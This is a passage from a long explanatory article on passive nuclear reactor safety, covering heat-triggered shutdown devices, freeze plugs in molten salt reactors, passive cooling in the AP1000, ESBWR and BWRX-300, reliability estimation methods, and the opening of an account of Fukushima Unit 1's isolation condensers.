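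The gas-cooled reactors also kept their helium during the tests. Helium under pressure carries heat around the core by natural convection, and the operators at HTR-PM controlled the pressure throughout to protect the equipment. If a pipe broke and the helium escaped, the core would have to lose its heat mainly by conduction and radiation. GRS says simple calculations show that this is enough, but the 2023 tests did not include a loss of helium.

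A leak could also let in air, which would oxidize the hot graphite. GRS considers serious damage possible but unlikely. Large amounts of air would enter early in an accident only if the reactor had two leaks at once, which would let air flow through it as through a chimney.

A water leak is a harder case because water in the core affects reactivity. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube would push water or steam toward the core. There it would help slow neutrons, which would raise the power. It would also react with the graphite and increase the pressure until the safety valves opened, giving fission products a way out of the reactor. HTR-PM's designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and provided ways to isolate it and relieve its pressure. Some of those protections need a valve to move, and the loss-of-cooling tests did not include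 a leak to test them.

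## Devices triggered by heat: magnets, expansion modules and freeze plugs

In a sodium-cooled reactor that loses its pumps, feedback has to bring the power down before the sodium boils. Large oxide-fueled cores have the least margin, because their fuel adds back a lot of reactivity as it cools, and boiling can add more. They also have no boron injection as a backup, so their engineered shutdown systems all rely on dropping rods. Designers have responded with devices that insert an absorber or let neutrons escape without a signal from the protection system. In its review of these devices, the IAEA counted more than 200 proposals.

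Such a device has to act quickly. In one analysis, a power reactor's pumps lose power while the rods stay out. The sodium in the hottest fuel assembly starts to boil after about 25 seconds, and fuel starts to melt after about 75. The trigger temperature must also be high enough to avoid spurious trips. Sodium typically leaves the core at about 550°C and boils at 930 to 960°C under reactor conditions. Most trigger temperatures are between 600 and 670°C.

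The device itself need not be very reliable, provided that it fails independently of the normal scram. The IAEA puts the failure probability of a modern protection system at about one in a million and the target for new designs at less than one in 100 million. An extra device that fails once in 100 demands would close that gap. But suppose that a tenth of scram failures come from bent channels, which would also stop the extra device's rod. The chance that both fail is then

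10⁻⁶ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

or 11 times the target. Improving the trigger would barely change this, which is why the IAEA counts it as a drawback that many of these devices still drop a solid rod into the core.

### Curie-point magnets

A magnetic material loses its magnetism above a temperature called its Curie point. If a suitable alloy forms part of the magnet that holds up a control rod, overheated sodium can release the rod directly. Japanese engineers use an electromagnet, so cutting its current also drops the rod. A Russian version uses a permanent magnet, which needs no current. Its holding force falls steeply near the Curie point but does not vanish. A mock-up that could hold 8.2 kilograms at room temperature could still hold 2.8 kilograms at 680°C, so the rod has to be heavy enough to break away.

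Engineers at Karlsruhe in Germany put the alloy in a separate switch above a fuel assembly. A magnet holds up a small weight, and the raised weight completes the circuit that powers the rod's electromagnet. When the alloy reaches 600°C, the weight falls and breaks the circuit. In a simulated loss of flow, the small sensor reached its Curie point only 1.5 seconds after the sodium around it reached that temperature, and the electromagnet released the rod 0.45 seconds later. Eight of these switches spent a long test period inside the KNK-II reactor at Karlsruhe. All still worked at the end, and their switching temperatures varied by no more than 4°C.

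Each switch also had a coil that let staff drop the weight as a test and then lift it again. A coil strong enough to lift the weight could also keep it from falling in an accident. The designers therefore fed the coil through a resistor and a capacitor, which allow only short pulses or a negligible steady current. A faulty or hostile controller could still send a command to the coil, but not supply enough steady current to hold the weight up.

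JAEA tested the Japanese magnet in Joyo, its experimental sodium-cooled reactor. JAEA's *Test for FBR safety (Development of SASS)* describes two experiments, one to irradiate the alloy and one to test whether the magnet could hold a dummy control rod. Takamatsu, Sekine and colleagues (2007) reported in *Demonstration of Control Rod Holding Stability of the Self Actuated Shutdown System* that the magnet held the dummy rod while the reactor ran. Irradiation did not impair the alloy, and the drive could reconnect to the rod and pull it out again.

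These results suggest that the magnet would cause few spurious trips, but they provide little evidence that it would let go in an accident. Engineers have studied its release mainly outside reactors. *Study on performance evaluation of Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS)* (Shimada, Kameyama and colleagues, 2023) presented a demonstration test in sodium.

Getting heat to the magnet remains a problem. Aizawa, Hiyama and colleagues stress that the device works properly only if hot coolant reaches the alloy efficiently. The Japanese design surrounds the magnet with a flow collector, which directs hot sodium from the core onto the magnet's fins. JAEA's *Developing a Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS) for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (2025) reports that water tests showed a region of slow flow near the collector's edge. Yamasaki (2025), in *ナトリウム冷却高速炉の自己作動型炉停止機構（SASS）の実装に向けて*, says the next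 step is to use these measurements to check the calculations that predict the magnet's performance, and gives the alloy's Curie point as about 660°C.

### Gas expansion modules at the FFTF

A gas expansion module is a steel pipe at the edge of the core, sealed at the top and open at the bottom, with argon trapped inside. It contains no absorber and has no moving mechanical parts. While the pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the pipe to a level above the fuel, and the sodium scatters escaping neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the argon expands and pushes the sodium down below the fuel, so more neutrons escape and reactivity falls.

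American engineers developed the module for the oxide-fueled FFTF. Lucoff (1987), in *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility*, reports that they placed nine modules around the core and first measured their effect with the reactor subcritical. At 227°C, stopping the pumps removed $1.31 of reactivity, or 14.5 cents per module. The calculated prediction had been 19.2 cents per module, about a third higher.

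In July 1986 the operators tripped the main pumps without a scram, starting from powers between 10% and 50% of the reactor's 400 megawatts. In the first series of tests, small auxiliary motors called pony motors kept the flow at 9% of normal, and the sodium leaving the instrumented fuel assemblies peaked at about 493°C. In the second series, the operators left these motors off, and only natural circulation moved the sodium. The highest temperature was about 510°C, in the test from 50% power, which was more than 400°C below boiling.

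The temperature in each test peaked twice. It first rose sharply because flow fell before the sodium level in the modules dropped far enough to affect the core. Power then fell faster than flow, and the sodium cooled. A second, broader peak followed as the modules finished emptying and flow leveled off while power was still declining slowly.

Thomas and colleagues describe the plant protection system as intentionally disabled during these tests. Lucoff gave more detail the following year, reporting that the engineers removed the automatic scram that normally follows a pump trip but kept a revised protection system designed to give comparable protection.

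The tests show that the modules can replace a scram after a loss of flow from half power in an oxide core of this size. They do not cover full power, and they provide little evidence of how the core would have behaved without the modules. Lucoff notes that the modules' effect overwhelmed the feedbacks from the core's structure and recommends further tests without the modules. The computer models also needed work, since a detailed calculation made after the 50% test put the peak temperature 22°C too high and about 40 seconds too late.

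Gas expansion modules respond only to a loss of pump pressure, so they do nothing if a control rod moves out or the plant stops removing heat while the pumps keep running. They are also less effective in a large core, where neutron leakage matters less. Restarting the pumps reverses their effect. At the FFTF, doing so with the control rods still out would have refilled the modules and returned roughly $1.30 to $1.60 of reactivity. A controller that runs the pumps can therefore undo the shutdown, unless something else has inserted the rods or locked the pumps off.

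### Rods held up by the coolant

Russian designers also use the coolant flow, but to hold an absorber rod above the core. The rod floats in the upward stream of sodium and falls into the core when the flow becomes too weak to support it. For the BN-600, a commercial reactor at Beloyarsk, they chose a threshold of 60% of normal flow so that the reactor could run on two of its three cooling loops without dropping the rod.

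They tested two such assemblies in BR-10, a small research reactor, one for a total of 218 days and the other for 1,020. The first rod dropped 38 times and the second at least 116 times, without jamming, and each drop took about a second. A rod for the BN-600 would take longer to act. After a pump failure, the flow would take about four seconds to fall to the threshold, and tests in water indicated that the rod would then need another five to six seconds to drop. According to the IAEA's summary of the calculations, this would keep the sodium leaving the core under about 720°C, at least 200°C below its boiling point.

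The flow needed to lift a fallen rod can differ greatly from the flow that holds it up. BR-10's rods rose again at 40% to 48% of the reactor's normal flow, so restarting the pumps could withdraw them. In the two BN-600 designs, lifting the rod from the bottom required 1.9 to 2.6 times the normal flow through its assembly, so normal pump operation could not raise it out of the core, although the rod drive still could.

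### Latches that expand or melt

Heat can also release a rod by making part of its support expand. Engineers working on the European Fast Reactor, a large design from the 1990s, built a device called ATHENa around a container with 14.6 liters of sodium. The container lengthens by about 1 millimeter per degree, ten times as much as an ordinary rod drive, and less than 5 millimeters of movement opens a latch. If the rod jams, the container keeps expanding and pushes on it with an initial force of about 10 kilonewtons, compared with the rod's weight of 0.8 kilonewtons. The device is fail-safe against a leak in the container, which would raise the pressure inside and release the rod.

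A simpler latch relies on two metals that expand by different amounts. In a South Korean design, a stainless steel sleeve 2.86 meters long surrounds a shaft made of a metal that expands less. If both become 100°C hotter than normal, the difference in length is

6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per °C × 100°C × 2.86 m ≈ 1.7 mm

This pushes the rod away from its electromagnet. Even a gap of about a millimeter weakens the magnet's pull enough to drop a 50-kilogram rod. But such a small movement leaves little tolerance for manufacturing errors and cannot drive in a jammed rod.

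The French company AREVA proposed replacing the central fuel pin in an assembly with a tube that holds pebbles of boron carbide above the core. The pebbles rest on an aluminum plug, which melts at 660°C and lets them fall. Pebbles can get through a bent channel more easily than a solid rod, but each tube holds few of them. At least half of the fuel assemblies would need a tube to stop the reactor safely after a loss of flow. Nobody can test a particular plug without destroying it, so engineers have to rely on tests of samples.

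| Device | Trigger | Response time | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie-point magnet | Sodium at about 600–670°C | About 2 seconds for the Karlsruhe switch, then the rod's fall | Hot sodium misses the alloy; magnet and rod stick together; rod jams |
| Gas expansion module | Falling pump pressure | Follows the pumps as they slow | Pumps keep running; leaking gas enters the core and adds reactivity |
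| Suspended rod | Flow below 50–60% of normal | 9–10 seconds after pump failure in the BN-600 design | Pumps keep running; deposits alter the flow; rod jams |
| Expansion latch | Sodium at about 500–600°C in the European designs | About 14 seconds | Deposits or sticking parts hold the latch shut |
| Melting plug | Sodium at about 660°C | 2–8 seconds after reaching the melting point | Too few tubes; pebbles jam |

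Suspended rods have come closest to ordinary use. The BN-800, a larger reactor at Beloyarsk that reached full power in 2016, has them as an additional shutdown system. They are set to drop when flow falls below half its normal value. Japan was still developing its Curie-point magnet in 2025, and Indian designers were also working on a passive system for loss of flow. The European Fast Reactor's designers did not adopt ATHENa. Gas expansion modules appeared in American and South Korean designs, but they are mainly limited to smaller plants because their effect is weak in large cores.

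### Freeze plugs

In many molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the liquid salt that carries away the heat. Operators can therefore stop the chain reaction by draining the fuel into a tank whose shape lets so many neutrons escape that the reaction can't continue. A freeze plug is a length of solid salt that blocks the drain pipe. A cooler keeps it frozen, and if the cooler loses power, the plug should melt and let the fuel drain out of the core by gravity.

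Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used this arrangement in the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a 7.5-megawatt reactor that ran from 1965 to 1969. *Preliminary investigation on the melting behavior of a freeze-valve* (Tiberga, Shafer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the operators used gas pressure to push salt up into the core, then blew cooling gas over a flattened section of the drain pipe to freeze the salt there. The plug was about 2 centimeters thick. It thawed in five minutes with an electric heater and in less than ten minutes from heat left in the pipe.

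The Molten Salt Fast Reactor, a European design, would produce 3,000 megawatts of heat and have sixteen plugs below its core. After a power failure, the salt has to drain before the reactor's structure reaches 1,200°C. Published estimates of the time available range from 480 to 1,340 seconds.

A simple calculation gives a result in the same range. The reactor holds 18 cubic meters of salt at an average of 750°C, and warming all of it by one degree takes about 79 megajoules. The decay-heat formula for a reactor that has run for a year gives about 560 seconds for the salt to reach 1,200°C, assuming that no heat escapes.

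Draining uses up part of this time. Van den Bergh (2016), in *Passive emergency drainage of the Molten Salt Fast Reactor*, calculated that emptying the core through a 3.5-meter pipe would take 80 to 121 seconds. A partly melted plug resists the flow almost 14 times as strongly as a fully melted one. If the structure can last only 480 seconds, the plug has about six minutes to open, less than the upper limit for passive thawing at Oak Ridge.

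### Getting heat to the plug

The current reference design relies on decay heat to melt the plugs. But after a power failure the pumps stop, and the hottest salt stays above the cooler salt near the drain. With little mixing, heat has to reach the plug by conduction, mostly through the pipe wall, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. Dividing the distance squared by the material's thermal diffusivity gives roughly eight hours for heat to cross 10 centimeters of liquid salt and 36 minutes for the same length of nickel-alloy pipe. A plug only a few degrees below its melting point can start to melt much sooner, but every extra centimeter of pipe delays it.

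Tiberga and colleagues simulated freeze plugs at different distances from the core and allowed 1,000 seconds for melting. A single plug met this limit only if it was within 10 centimeters of the core, which is too close to leave room for the cooling equipment or to protect the plug from temperature swings in the core. They also simulated seven small plugs in a copper plate, since a larger contact area should speed up melting. This design generally did worse because salt froze in a layer on top of the plate. The team concluded that a plug melted only by decay heat was "likely to be unfeasible".

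The simulation left out convection and thermal radiation, so it probably overestimated the melting time. It also used copper for the metal around the plug. Copper melts at 1,085°C, so a real plant would need a different material that conducts heat nearly as well.

The proposed remedy is to keep blocks of hot steel next to the pipe. The plug stays frozen while the cooler runs. When the cooler stops, heat from the steel melts the plug without waiting for heat from the core. *Design and Melting Behavior of the MSFR Freeze Plug*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes heating rings that supply this heat. A test loop in Grenoble, France, already uses steel blocks in this way. But the blocks must be hot when the power fails, so a broken heater could disable the plug without affecting normal operation. The plant would need to monitor the blocks' temperature.

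Designers also have to choose how cold to keep the plug. If it is only slightly below its melting point, a brief fault in the cooler or a rise in core temperature could drain the reactor unnecessarily. This would shut the reactor down, but the operators would have to return the salt to the core and freeze a new plug. A colder plug makes this less likely but takes longer to melt.

Tiberga's group treated a power failure as the most demanding case, because in other accidents the operators would still have electricity to open other drain valves. The plug therefore protects better against the controller losing power than against the controller misusing it. A controller that kept the cooler running and the other valves shut could delay or prevent draining. To make the plug independent of the controller, the plant would need a separate temperature switch that cuts off the cooler and that the controller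 cannot override.

Draining the salt moves its decay heat to the tank but doesn't remove it. An hour after shutdown, with all the salt in the tank and no cooling, that heat would still warm the salt by about 24°C a minute. The European design therefore drains the salt into underground tanks with passive cooling, which has to keep working long after the plug has melted.

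## Cooling without pumps and how reliable it is

After a scram, or after a hot core has reduced its own power, the plant must still remove decay heat for days. Most water-cooled plants do this with electric pumps, and have diesel generators in case grid power fails. In a passive plant, evaporation, condensation and differences in density move the heat. These processes need no power supply, but the forces driving them are small, so a passive plant can fail in ways that rarely affect a pumped one.

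### The AP1000's route to the outside air

The AP1000 is a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor that produces 3,415 megawatts of heat and about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. Westinghouse's *Passive Core Cooling System*, part of the plant's design document, describes how the reactor is cooled when the steam generators stop working and no pipe has broken. Hot water rises from a pipe leaving the reactor into a heat exchanger, a bank of C-shaped tubes in a large tank of cold water inside the containment. There the water cools, becomes denser and sinks back toward the reactor. The heat exchanger sits above the coolant pipes, so the water keeps circulating without a pump.

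After about two hours the water in the tank starts to boil. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, and a gutter returns the water to the tank. Outside the vessel, warm air rises through the gap between the steel and the surrounding concrete building, drawing in cool air from outdoors. Water from another tank at the top of the building also runs down over the steel.

In normal operation, closed valves at the heat exchanger's outlet prevent this flow. They open on a signal or if they lose air pressure. The inlet is always open, so the tubes are already full of reactor water at the temperature of the tank. The density difference that drives the flow therefore exists before the valves open.

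IAEA's *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* describes a different sequence for a broken pipe. Two tanks of cold, borated water, already at reactor pressure, start draining into the reactor vessel. As their level falls, valves open in four stages and vent steam from the reactor. The falling pressure lets compressed nitrogen push water in from two accumulators, and then the large tank drains into the vessel by gravity. Eventually water floods the lower containment to a level above the reactor vessel. This water flows into the vessel and boils in the core, and the steam condenses on the containment wall and runs back down.

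According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the AP1000 has a grace period of at least 72 hours without operator action, outside power or its own diesel generators. The decay-heat formula shows that a reactor of this size releases about 4,200 gigajoules in that time, enough to boil away nearly 1,900 tonnes of water already at boiling point. The staff may then have to refill the tanks or restart pumps that remove the heat directly. By then the decay heat has fallen to about 11.5 megawatts, which evaporates about 5 liters of water a second, so a small pump can replace what is lost. The NRC's position is that the staff must be able to keep the plant cool at this stage with equipment on site.

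### Condensers in a pool

The ESBWR is a General Electric boiling water reactor that produces 4,500 megawatts of heat and has no recirculation pumps even in normal operation. A tall chimney above the core holds a mixture of steam and water, and the heavier water outside the chimney pushes coolant through the core.

If the plant cuts the reactor off from its turbine, isolation condensers cool the reactor. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes in a pool high in the building, where it condenses, and the water flows back by gravity. The pool boils and vents its steam to the atmosphere. The process starts when a valve opens in the pipe that returns the water to the reactor.

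For a broken pipe, the IAEA describes a sequence similar to the AP1000's. If two of four sensor channels show low water for at least 10 seconds, valves depressurize the reactor, and three pools holding about 2,000 cubic meters drain into it. Steam from the reactor enters the containment, where six further condensers can remove 11 megawatts each, or 66 in total. These condensers are always open to the containment and need no signal. By the decay-heat formula, the reactor's output drops below 66 megawatts after about 16 minutes. Until then, a large pool inside the containment absorbs most of the steam.

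The drained water can keep the core covered for at least 72 hours. Over three days, decay heat could boil away about 2,400 tonnes of water, so someone eventually has to refill the condenser pools.

The BWRX-300, a smaller reactor based on the ESBWR, has three isolation condenser loops that can each remove 33 megawatts of heat, and one loop is enough to cool the reactor. *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems* (Galushin, Trundle and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each loop has the same pair of return valves as the ESBWR. Either valve can start the loop. One stays in its current position if it loses power, and the other opens if it loses its nitrogen supply.

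### Cooling through the vessel wall

The tests at HTTR and HTR-PM showed that a gas-cooled reactor can lose its decay heat through the vessel wall. WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a report by European nuclear regulators, notes that such reactors commonly rely on thermal radiation alone, which requires no moving parts. A sodium-cooled reactor can lose heat the same way, with the sodium carrying it from the core to the wall.

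The heat radiated by each square meter of vessel is

q = εσ(T₁⁴ − T₂⁴)

where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the vessel and the surface facing it, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and ε is an effective emissivity. If ε is 0.7 and the facing surface is at 50°C, a vessel at 300°C loses 3.8 kilowatts per square meter. At 400°C it loses 7.7 kilowatts, twice as much. A 250-megawatt reactor, the size of one HTR-PM unit, produces about 1.2 megawatts of decay heat a day after shutdown. It would need about 310 square meters of vessel surface at 300°C, or 150 at 400°C. If cooling falls short, the vessel warms until the two balance, provided that the steel and the fuel can tolerate the temperature.

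The grace period depends on what cools the facing surface. If outside air rises past it by natural draft, cooling needs no stored water and can continue as long as the ducts stay clear. If water cools it, someone must keep that water circulating or replace what boils off. The HTR-PM tests did not establish how long such a plant could go without attention.

### The parts that still have to act

Most of these systems belong to category D, the least passive of the IAEA's categories, because they need a signal to start.

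| System | IAEA category | What has to act | Could closing a valve stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 heat exchanger | D | Outlet valves open; gutter drain closes | Yes |
| AP1000 accumulators | C | Check valves open as reactor pressure falls | Yes |
| AP1000 gravity injection | D | Depressurization, explosive and check valves open | Not by reclosing the explosive valves |
| AP1000 containment cooling | B for air, D for water | Drain valves open on the upper tank | Only the water |
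| ESBWR and BWRX-300 isolation condensers | D | A return valve opens | Yes |
| ESBWR gravity injection | D | Depressurization and explosive valves open | Not by reclosing the explosive valves |
| ESBWR containment condensers | B | Nothing | No |
| Vessel-wall cooling | A for radiation and conduction, B for moving air | Nothing | No, if air removes the heat |

An explosive valve, or squib valve, contains a small charge that opens it permanently, so no later command from a faulty or hostile controller can close it. But the charge needs current from a battery to fire, so the valve is not fail-safe against a loss of power. The AP1000's heat exchanger valves, in contrast, open when they lose air pressure.

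Explosive valves need power, as do emergency injection circuits. Designers accept this because a false start can do harm. WENRA points out that accidentally starting a passive system could depressurize the reactor or breach the containment.

The AP1000's safety systems have no pumps, but they do depend on batteries, instruments and valves that change position once. The NRC describes a calculation that assumed only the safety-grade systems were available. The estimated frequency of a large radioactive release was above the agency's guideline of one per million reactor-years. It fell below the guideline when the analysts included a separate set of manual controls, which let operators trip the reactor and open the passive systems' valves. The plant's operating rules therefore cover these controls. Although the plant can cool itself for three days without operators, it still benefits from having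 people who can start the cooling if the automatic signal fails.

### How small the driving force is

In a natural-circulation loop, a column of cool, dense water pushes up a column of warm, lighter water. The pressure available to move the water is the difference in density times gravity times the height of the columns. Near its boiling pressure, water has a density of about 799 kilograms per cubic meter at 250°C and 732 at 290°C. For columns 10 meters high,

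Δp = (799 − 732) kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 10 m ≈ 6.6 kPa

or about the pressure under two-thirds of a meter of cold water. A main coolant pump in a pressurized water reactor typically adds several hundred kilopascals, on the order of 100 times as much.

Such a small pressure can still be enough. Friction in a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow, so a hundredth of the pressure moves about a tenth of the normal flow. An hour after shutdown, the reactor produces only about 1% of its full power. The loop also corrects itself to some extent, because slower water spends longer in the core, gets hotter and increases the difference in density. Combining these two effects gives

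flow ∝ (heat/resistance)^(1/3)

This means that even if deposits or a bent pipe made the resistance eight times as great, the flow would only halve.

The loop is much less tolerant of a fixed loss of pressure. If gas collects at the top and fills part of the descending pipe, each centimeter of gas removes the weight of a centimeter of cool water, and 84 centimeters cancels the entire 6.6 kilopascals. In a pumped loop, the same gas would reduce the pressure by about 1%.

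Check valves create a similar problem. If one needs 3 kilopascals to open, it uses nearly half of the driving force, and a little corrosion could keep it shut. A pump would easily force it open.

The driving force also depends on temperature. It falls by almost a quarter if the water in the cool column warms from 250°C to 260°C while the hot column stays at 290°C. The cool column can warm this much simply because the tank that absorbs the heat is warming up.

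Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000, took precautions against some of these problems. It put a vertical stub at the highest point of the heat exchanger's inlet pipe to collect gas, with detectors that alert operators to vent it. The check valves below the two high-pressure water tanks are normally open. The design also keeps the pressure difference across the gravity-injection check valves small in normal operation. The NRC judged that these measures and a large test program reduced the uncertainty about the plant's passive systems but did not eliminate it.

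### When every part works and the cooling fails

*Considerations on the performance and reliability of passive safety systems* (2016), from the French nuclear safety research institute IRSN, uses "functional failure" for a system that does not perform as required despite having no mechanical or electrical fault. Every valve opens and every pipe is intact, but the flow is too weak because conditions differ from those the designers expected.

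Gas is a common concern in condensers because it collects as steam turns to water, covering the tubes and keeping fresh steam away. In the ESBWR's containment condensers, higher pressure in one part of the containment pushes the gas into another. According to the IAEA, this pressure difference disappears while the gravity pools are draining, and the condensers do not work then. The design allows for this because cold water from the pools cools the core.

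Gas could also interrupt natural circulation in the APWR+, a Japanese design that relies on its steam generators after a small leak. Nitrogen dissolved in the accumulators' water could collect at the top of the steam generator tubes and stop the flow. Japanese companies tested this in a loop that simulated the reactor, and the circulation continued.

A dispute about the AP1000 shows how hard it can be to determine how long a passive system will keep working. Westinghouse stated in its design document that the heat exchanger could remove decay heat for an "indefinite" time. It can do so only if nearly all the steam from the tank condenses on the containment wall and runs back through the gutter. Some of the steam condenses on other cold surfaces, and some of the water drips off at obstructions on the wall. If too much water fails to return, the level in the tank falls and exposes the heat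 exchanger's tubes, even though no equipment has broken.

In 2014, after changes to how the condensate returns, NRC staff asked what "indefinite" meant. Waters (2014) sent a draft answer, *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, on behalf of Duke Energy, which planned to build two AP1000s in Florida. The draft proposed defining the heat exchanger's safety task as at least 72 hours of operation. It also said operators would have to act to keep the closed loop running that long, because otherwise the plant would automatically depressurize and switch to gravity injection. In one analysis, the draft lowered the limit on blocked tubes from 8% to 5% of the heat exchanger's area.

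The dispute showed that the length of the grace period depended on how much water dripped off a wall, but not that the plant was unsafe. NRC staff thought the modified system could probably run for substantially longer than 72 hours. The NRC (2015) was still receiving supplements to the design change request the following May.

A functional failure can also affect several systems at once if they depend on the same physical process. IRSN gives the example of the AP1000's containment cooling, which is meant both to help prevent the core from melting and to protect the containment if it does melt. If air and water cool the steel less well than expected, both protections weaken.

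### Estimating the chance of a functional failure

Analysts can count how often similar pumps have failed to start, but they have no such record for natural circulation in a particular plant. A European research project developed Reliability Methods for Passive Systems (RMPS), which uses a computer model to estimate the probability that natural circulation will fail.

Analysts begin by choosing one accident, because a cooling loop may work well in one situation and poorly in another. They define failure as crossing a threshold, such as a maximum fuel temperature, within a given time. They list the uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's initial pressure, the pool's temperature, the friction in the pipes and the rate of heat transfer. They give each input a range and a probability distribution, based on data where possible and otherwise on expert judgment. A sensitivity analysis identifies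 the inputs that matter most.

The next step is to run a thermal-hydraulic code, a program that calculates flow and heat transfer, many times with different values drawn from these distributions. For a temperature limit, the margin in each run is

M = T_limit − T_peak

and the system fails if M is zero or less. The probability of failure is the total probability of all the combinations of inputs for which that happens:

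P_f = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with M(x) ≤ 0

Here x is the full set of inputs and f(x) is their joint probability density. The simplest estimate of P_f is the fraction of runs that fail.

If the probability of failure is one in a million, it takes a million simulation runs on average to find one failure, and each run can take hours. CORDIS, the European Union's record of research projects, reports that analysts often have to replace the detailed model with a simpler mathematical approximation. They can also fit a probability distribution to a limited number of runs and extrapolate from it.

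Finally, the analysts add the result to the plant's fault tree. In *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis*, Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain that the system fails if its hardware fails or if the physical process it relies on doesn't provide enough cooling. They also warn against treating linked inputs as independent. For example, a hot day might warm both the outside air and the water in a tank, so an analysis that varied the two temperatures separately would underestimate how often both are high.

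### A result for the BWRX-300

Galushin and colleagues applied this method to the isolation condensers of the BWRX-300, for a reactor trip from full power with one loop working. Across 93 runs, the peak temperature of the fuel cladding averaged 296°C, with a standard deviation of 0.05°C, against a limit of 1,204°C. Pressure peaked at about 7.8 megapascals, roughly half its limit. Every statistical model they tried gave a failure probability of effectively zero.

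They did not accept that figure, because their analysis covered only some of the uncertain inputs. It left out trapped gas, unstable flow and interactions between parallel loops. They instead assigned each loop a one in 10 million chance of functional failure. They based this judgment on the least likely component failure in their plant model and on a published result for another reactor.

The calculated failure probability of zero shows a very large margin in the simulated cases. But 93 runs without a failure alone show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 3%. The zero comes from extrapolating a distribution whose average is about 18,000 standard deviations from the limit. At that distance, the greatest uncertainty is whether the model includes everything that could go wrong.

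With all three loops available, the estimated chance of losing the whole system on demand was 0.254 in a million. About 82% of this came from false signals that close isolation valves, often while another loop is out for maintenance. A shared failure of the heat exchangers contributed another 16%, and failure of natural circulation contributed almost nothing. Isolation logic also cut off the isolation condensers at Fukushima Unit 1.

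Galushin and colleagues then raised the probability of functional failure in their model 100-fold, to one in 100,000 for each loop, and the estimated frequency of core damage rose by only 0.6%. But they had assumed that the loops would fail independently. The three loops are identical and would operate under similar conditions, so a weakness in one could easily affect them all. If functional failure always affected all three together, a probability of one in 100,000 would raise the chance of losing the system about 40-fold, to around 10 in a million. The physics therefore seems unimportant largely because the model treats the loops as independent.

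The same paper gives a failure probability of 2.13 in a thousand for the ESBWR's isolation condensers, over 8,000 times the figure for the BWRX-300. The difference arises mainly because the analyses assumed that the ESBWR needs two of its four loops, while the BWRX-300 needs one of three, and that an ESBWR loop would be out for maintenance about 13 times as often.

### The case for passive cooling and the regulators' concerns

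Designers argue that a system with fewer parts has fewer ways to fail. A passive plant needs no safety-grade pumps or diesel generators, and its operators have less to do in an emergency. The IAEA adds that a passive design avoids the cost of installing and maintaining several pumps with independent power supplies.

This argument is strongest for a loss of all alternating current. The AP1000 has two standby diesel generators, but its safety case does not depend on them. The risk analysis in Duke Energy's submission assumes that the plant loses grid power 0.12 times a year and that both diesels then fail 2.09% of the time, which works out to one complete loss about every 400 years for each plant. This would be an emergency from the first hour at a plant that depends on electric pumps, but an AP1000 can stay cool without alternating current for three days.

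WENRA agrees that passive systems can extend the grace period and reduce the opportunities for human error. Its main concern is that a passive system may work only within a narrow range of conditions. Hot weather can reduce the cooling of a system that relies on outside air, a fire can disturb the temperature differences that drive a cooling loop, and an earthquake can bend a pipe. A tool left behind after maintenance might obstruct a weak flow. Staff also still need electricity for lighting, ventilation and the instruments that show whether the cooling is working.

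The regulators also want designs to stay well away from "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the outcome. In gravity injection, for example, ten meters of cold water produces a pressure of about 98 kilopascals, so water flows into the reactor if the pressure there is 90 kilopascals above that in the containment, but not if it is 100 kilopascals above. The AP1000 normally runs at 15,500 kilopascals, so its depressurization valves have to remove almost all of that pressure before water can flow from the large tank.

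Passive cooling systems are harder to test than a pump, which staff can start every month. Firing an explosive valve to test it destroys it. IRSN notes that it is difficult to test how well a containment removes heat by condensation during normal operation, because the containment is not full of steam. Designers therefore depend on smaller test facilities and have to show that the results apply at full size. For the AP600, the AP1000's smaller predecessor, Westinghouse and American government agencies used facilities in Italy, Oregon and Japan.

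Backup pumps help, but they complicate the analysis. IRSN warns that active equipment could keep the pressure up or change the temperatures that the passive flow depends on. The NRC nevertheless concluded that the remaining uncertainty made the AP1000's active systems more important. It required controls on the availability of several, including pumps that can inject water and the generators that power them.

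Needing no power for three days is still an advantage, but these concerns undermine the claim that a system is reliable because gravity never fails. The best evidence that a particular design is reliable is a wide safety margin across a realistic range of conditions, including trapped gas and partly open valves.

### Where the designs stand

AP1000s are operating in China and the United States, and the first BWRX-300 is under construction at Darlington in Ontario. No one has bought an ESBWR. In 2025 NRC staff reviewed a newer version of the small passive reactor designed by the American company NuScale, and their review includes *Engineered Safety Features*.

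Methods for estimating the reliability of these systems are less settled than the designs. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, published guidance in 2025 that combines several earlier approaches. Thornsbury and colleagues report that the treatment of uncertainty can change a reliability estimate by orders of magnitude. They also report that regulators usually accept such estimates only as supporting evidence, and look more closely at whether a design has adequate margins than at the exact probability.

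Operating experience with passive cooling will accumulate slowly. An AP1000's ordinary pumps respond first to most disturbances, so the plant may run successfully for years while rarely having to cool itself without them.

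## The Fukushima Unit 1 cooling system closed by its own fail-safe logic

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had been in service for 40 years when an earthquake and tsunami struck on March 11, 2011, but nobody on its shift team had ever operated its passive cooling system, a pair of isolation condensers. These were an older version of the ones in the ESBWR, and they worked after the earthquake. When the tsunami cut off the electricity, a circuit meant to protect against broken pipes closed the condensers' valves. Fuel damage probably began less than three hours later.

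### The valves and the pipe-break detector

In each condenser, A and B, steam from the reactor condensed in a tank of about 100 cubic meters of water and flowed back by gravity, so only the valves needed power. Vents in the building's wall released the steam that boiled off the tank. According to the American Nuclear Society, the steam line normally stayed open and the return line closed, and the tanks held enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

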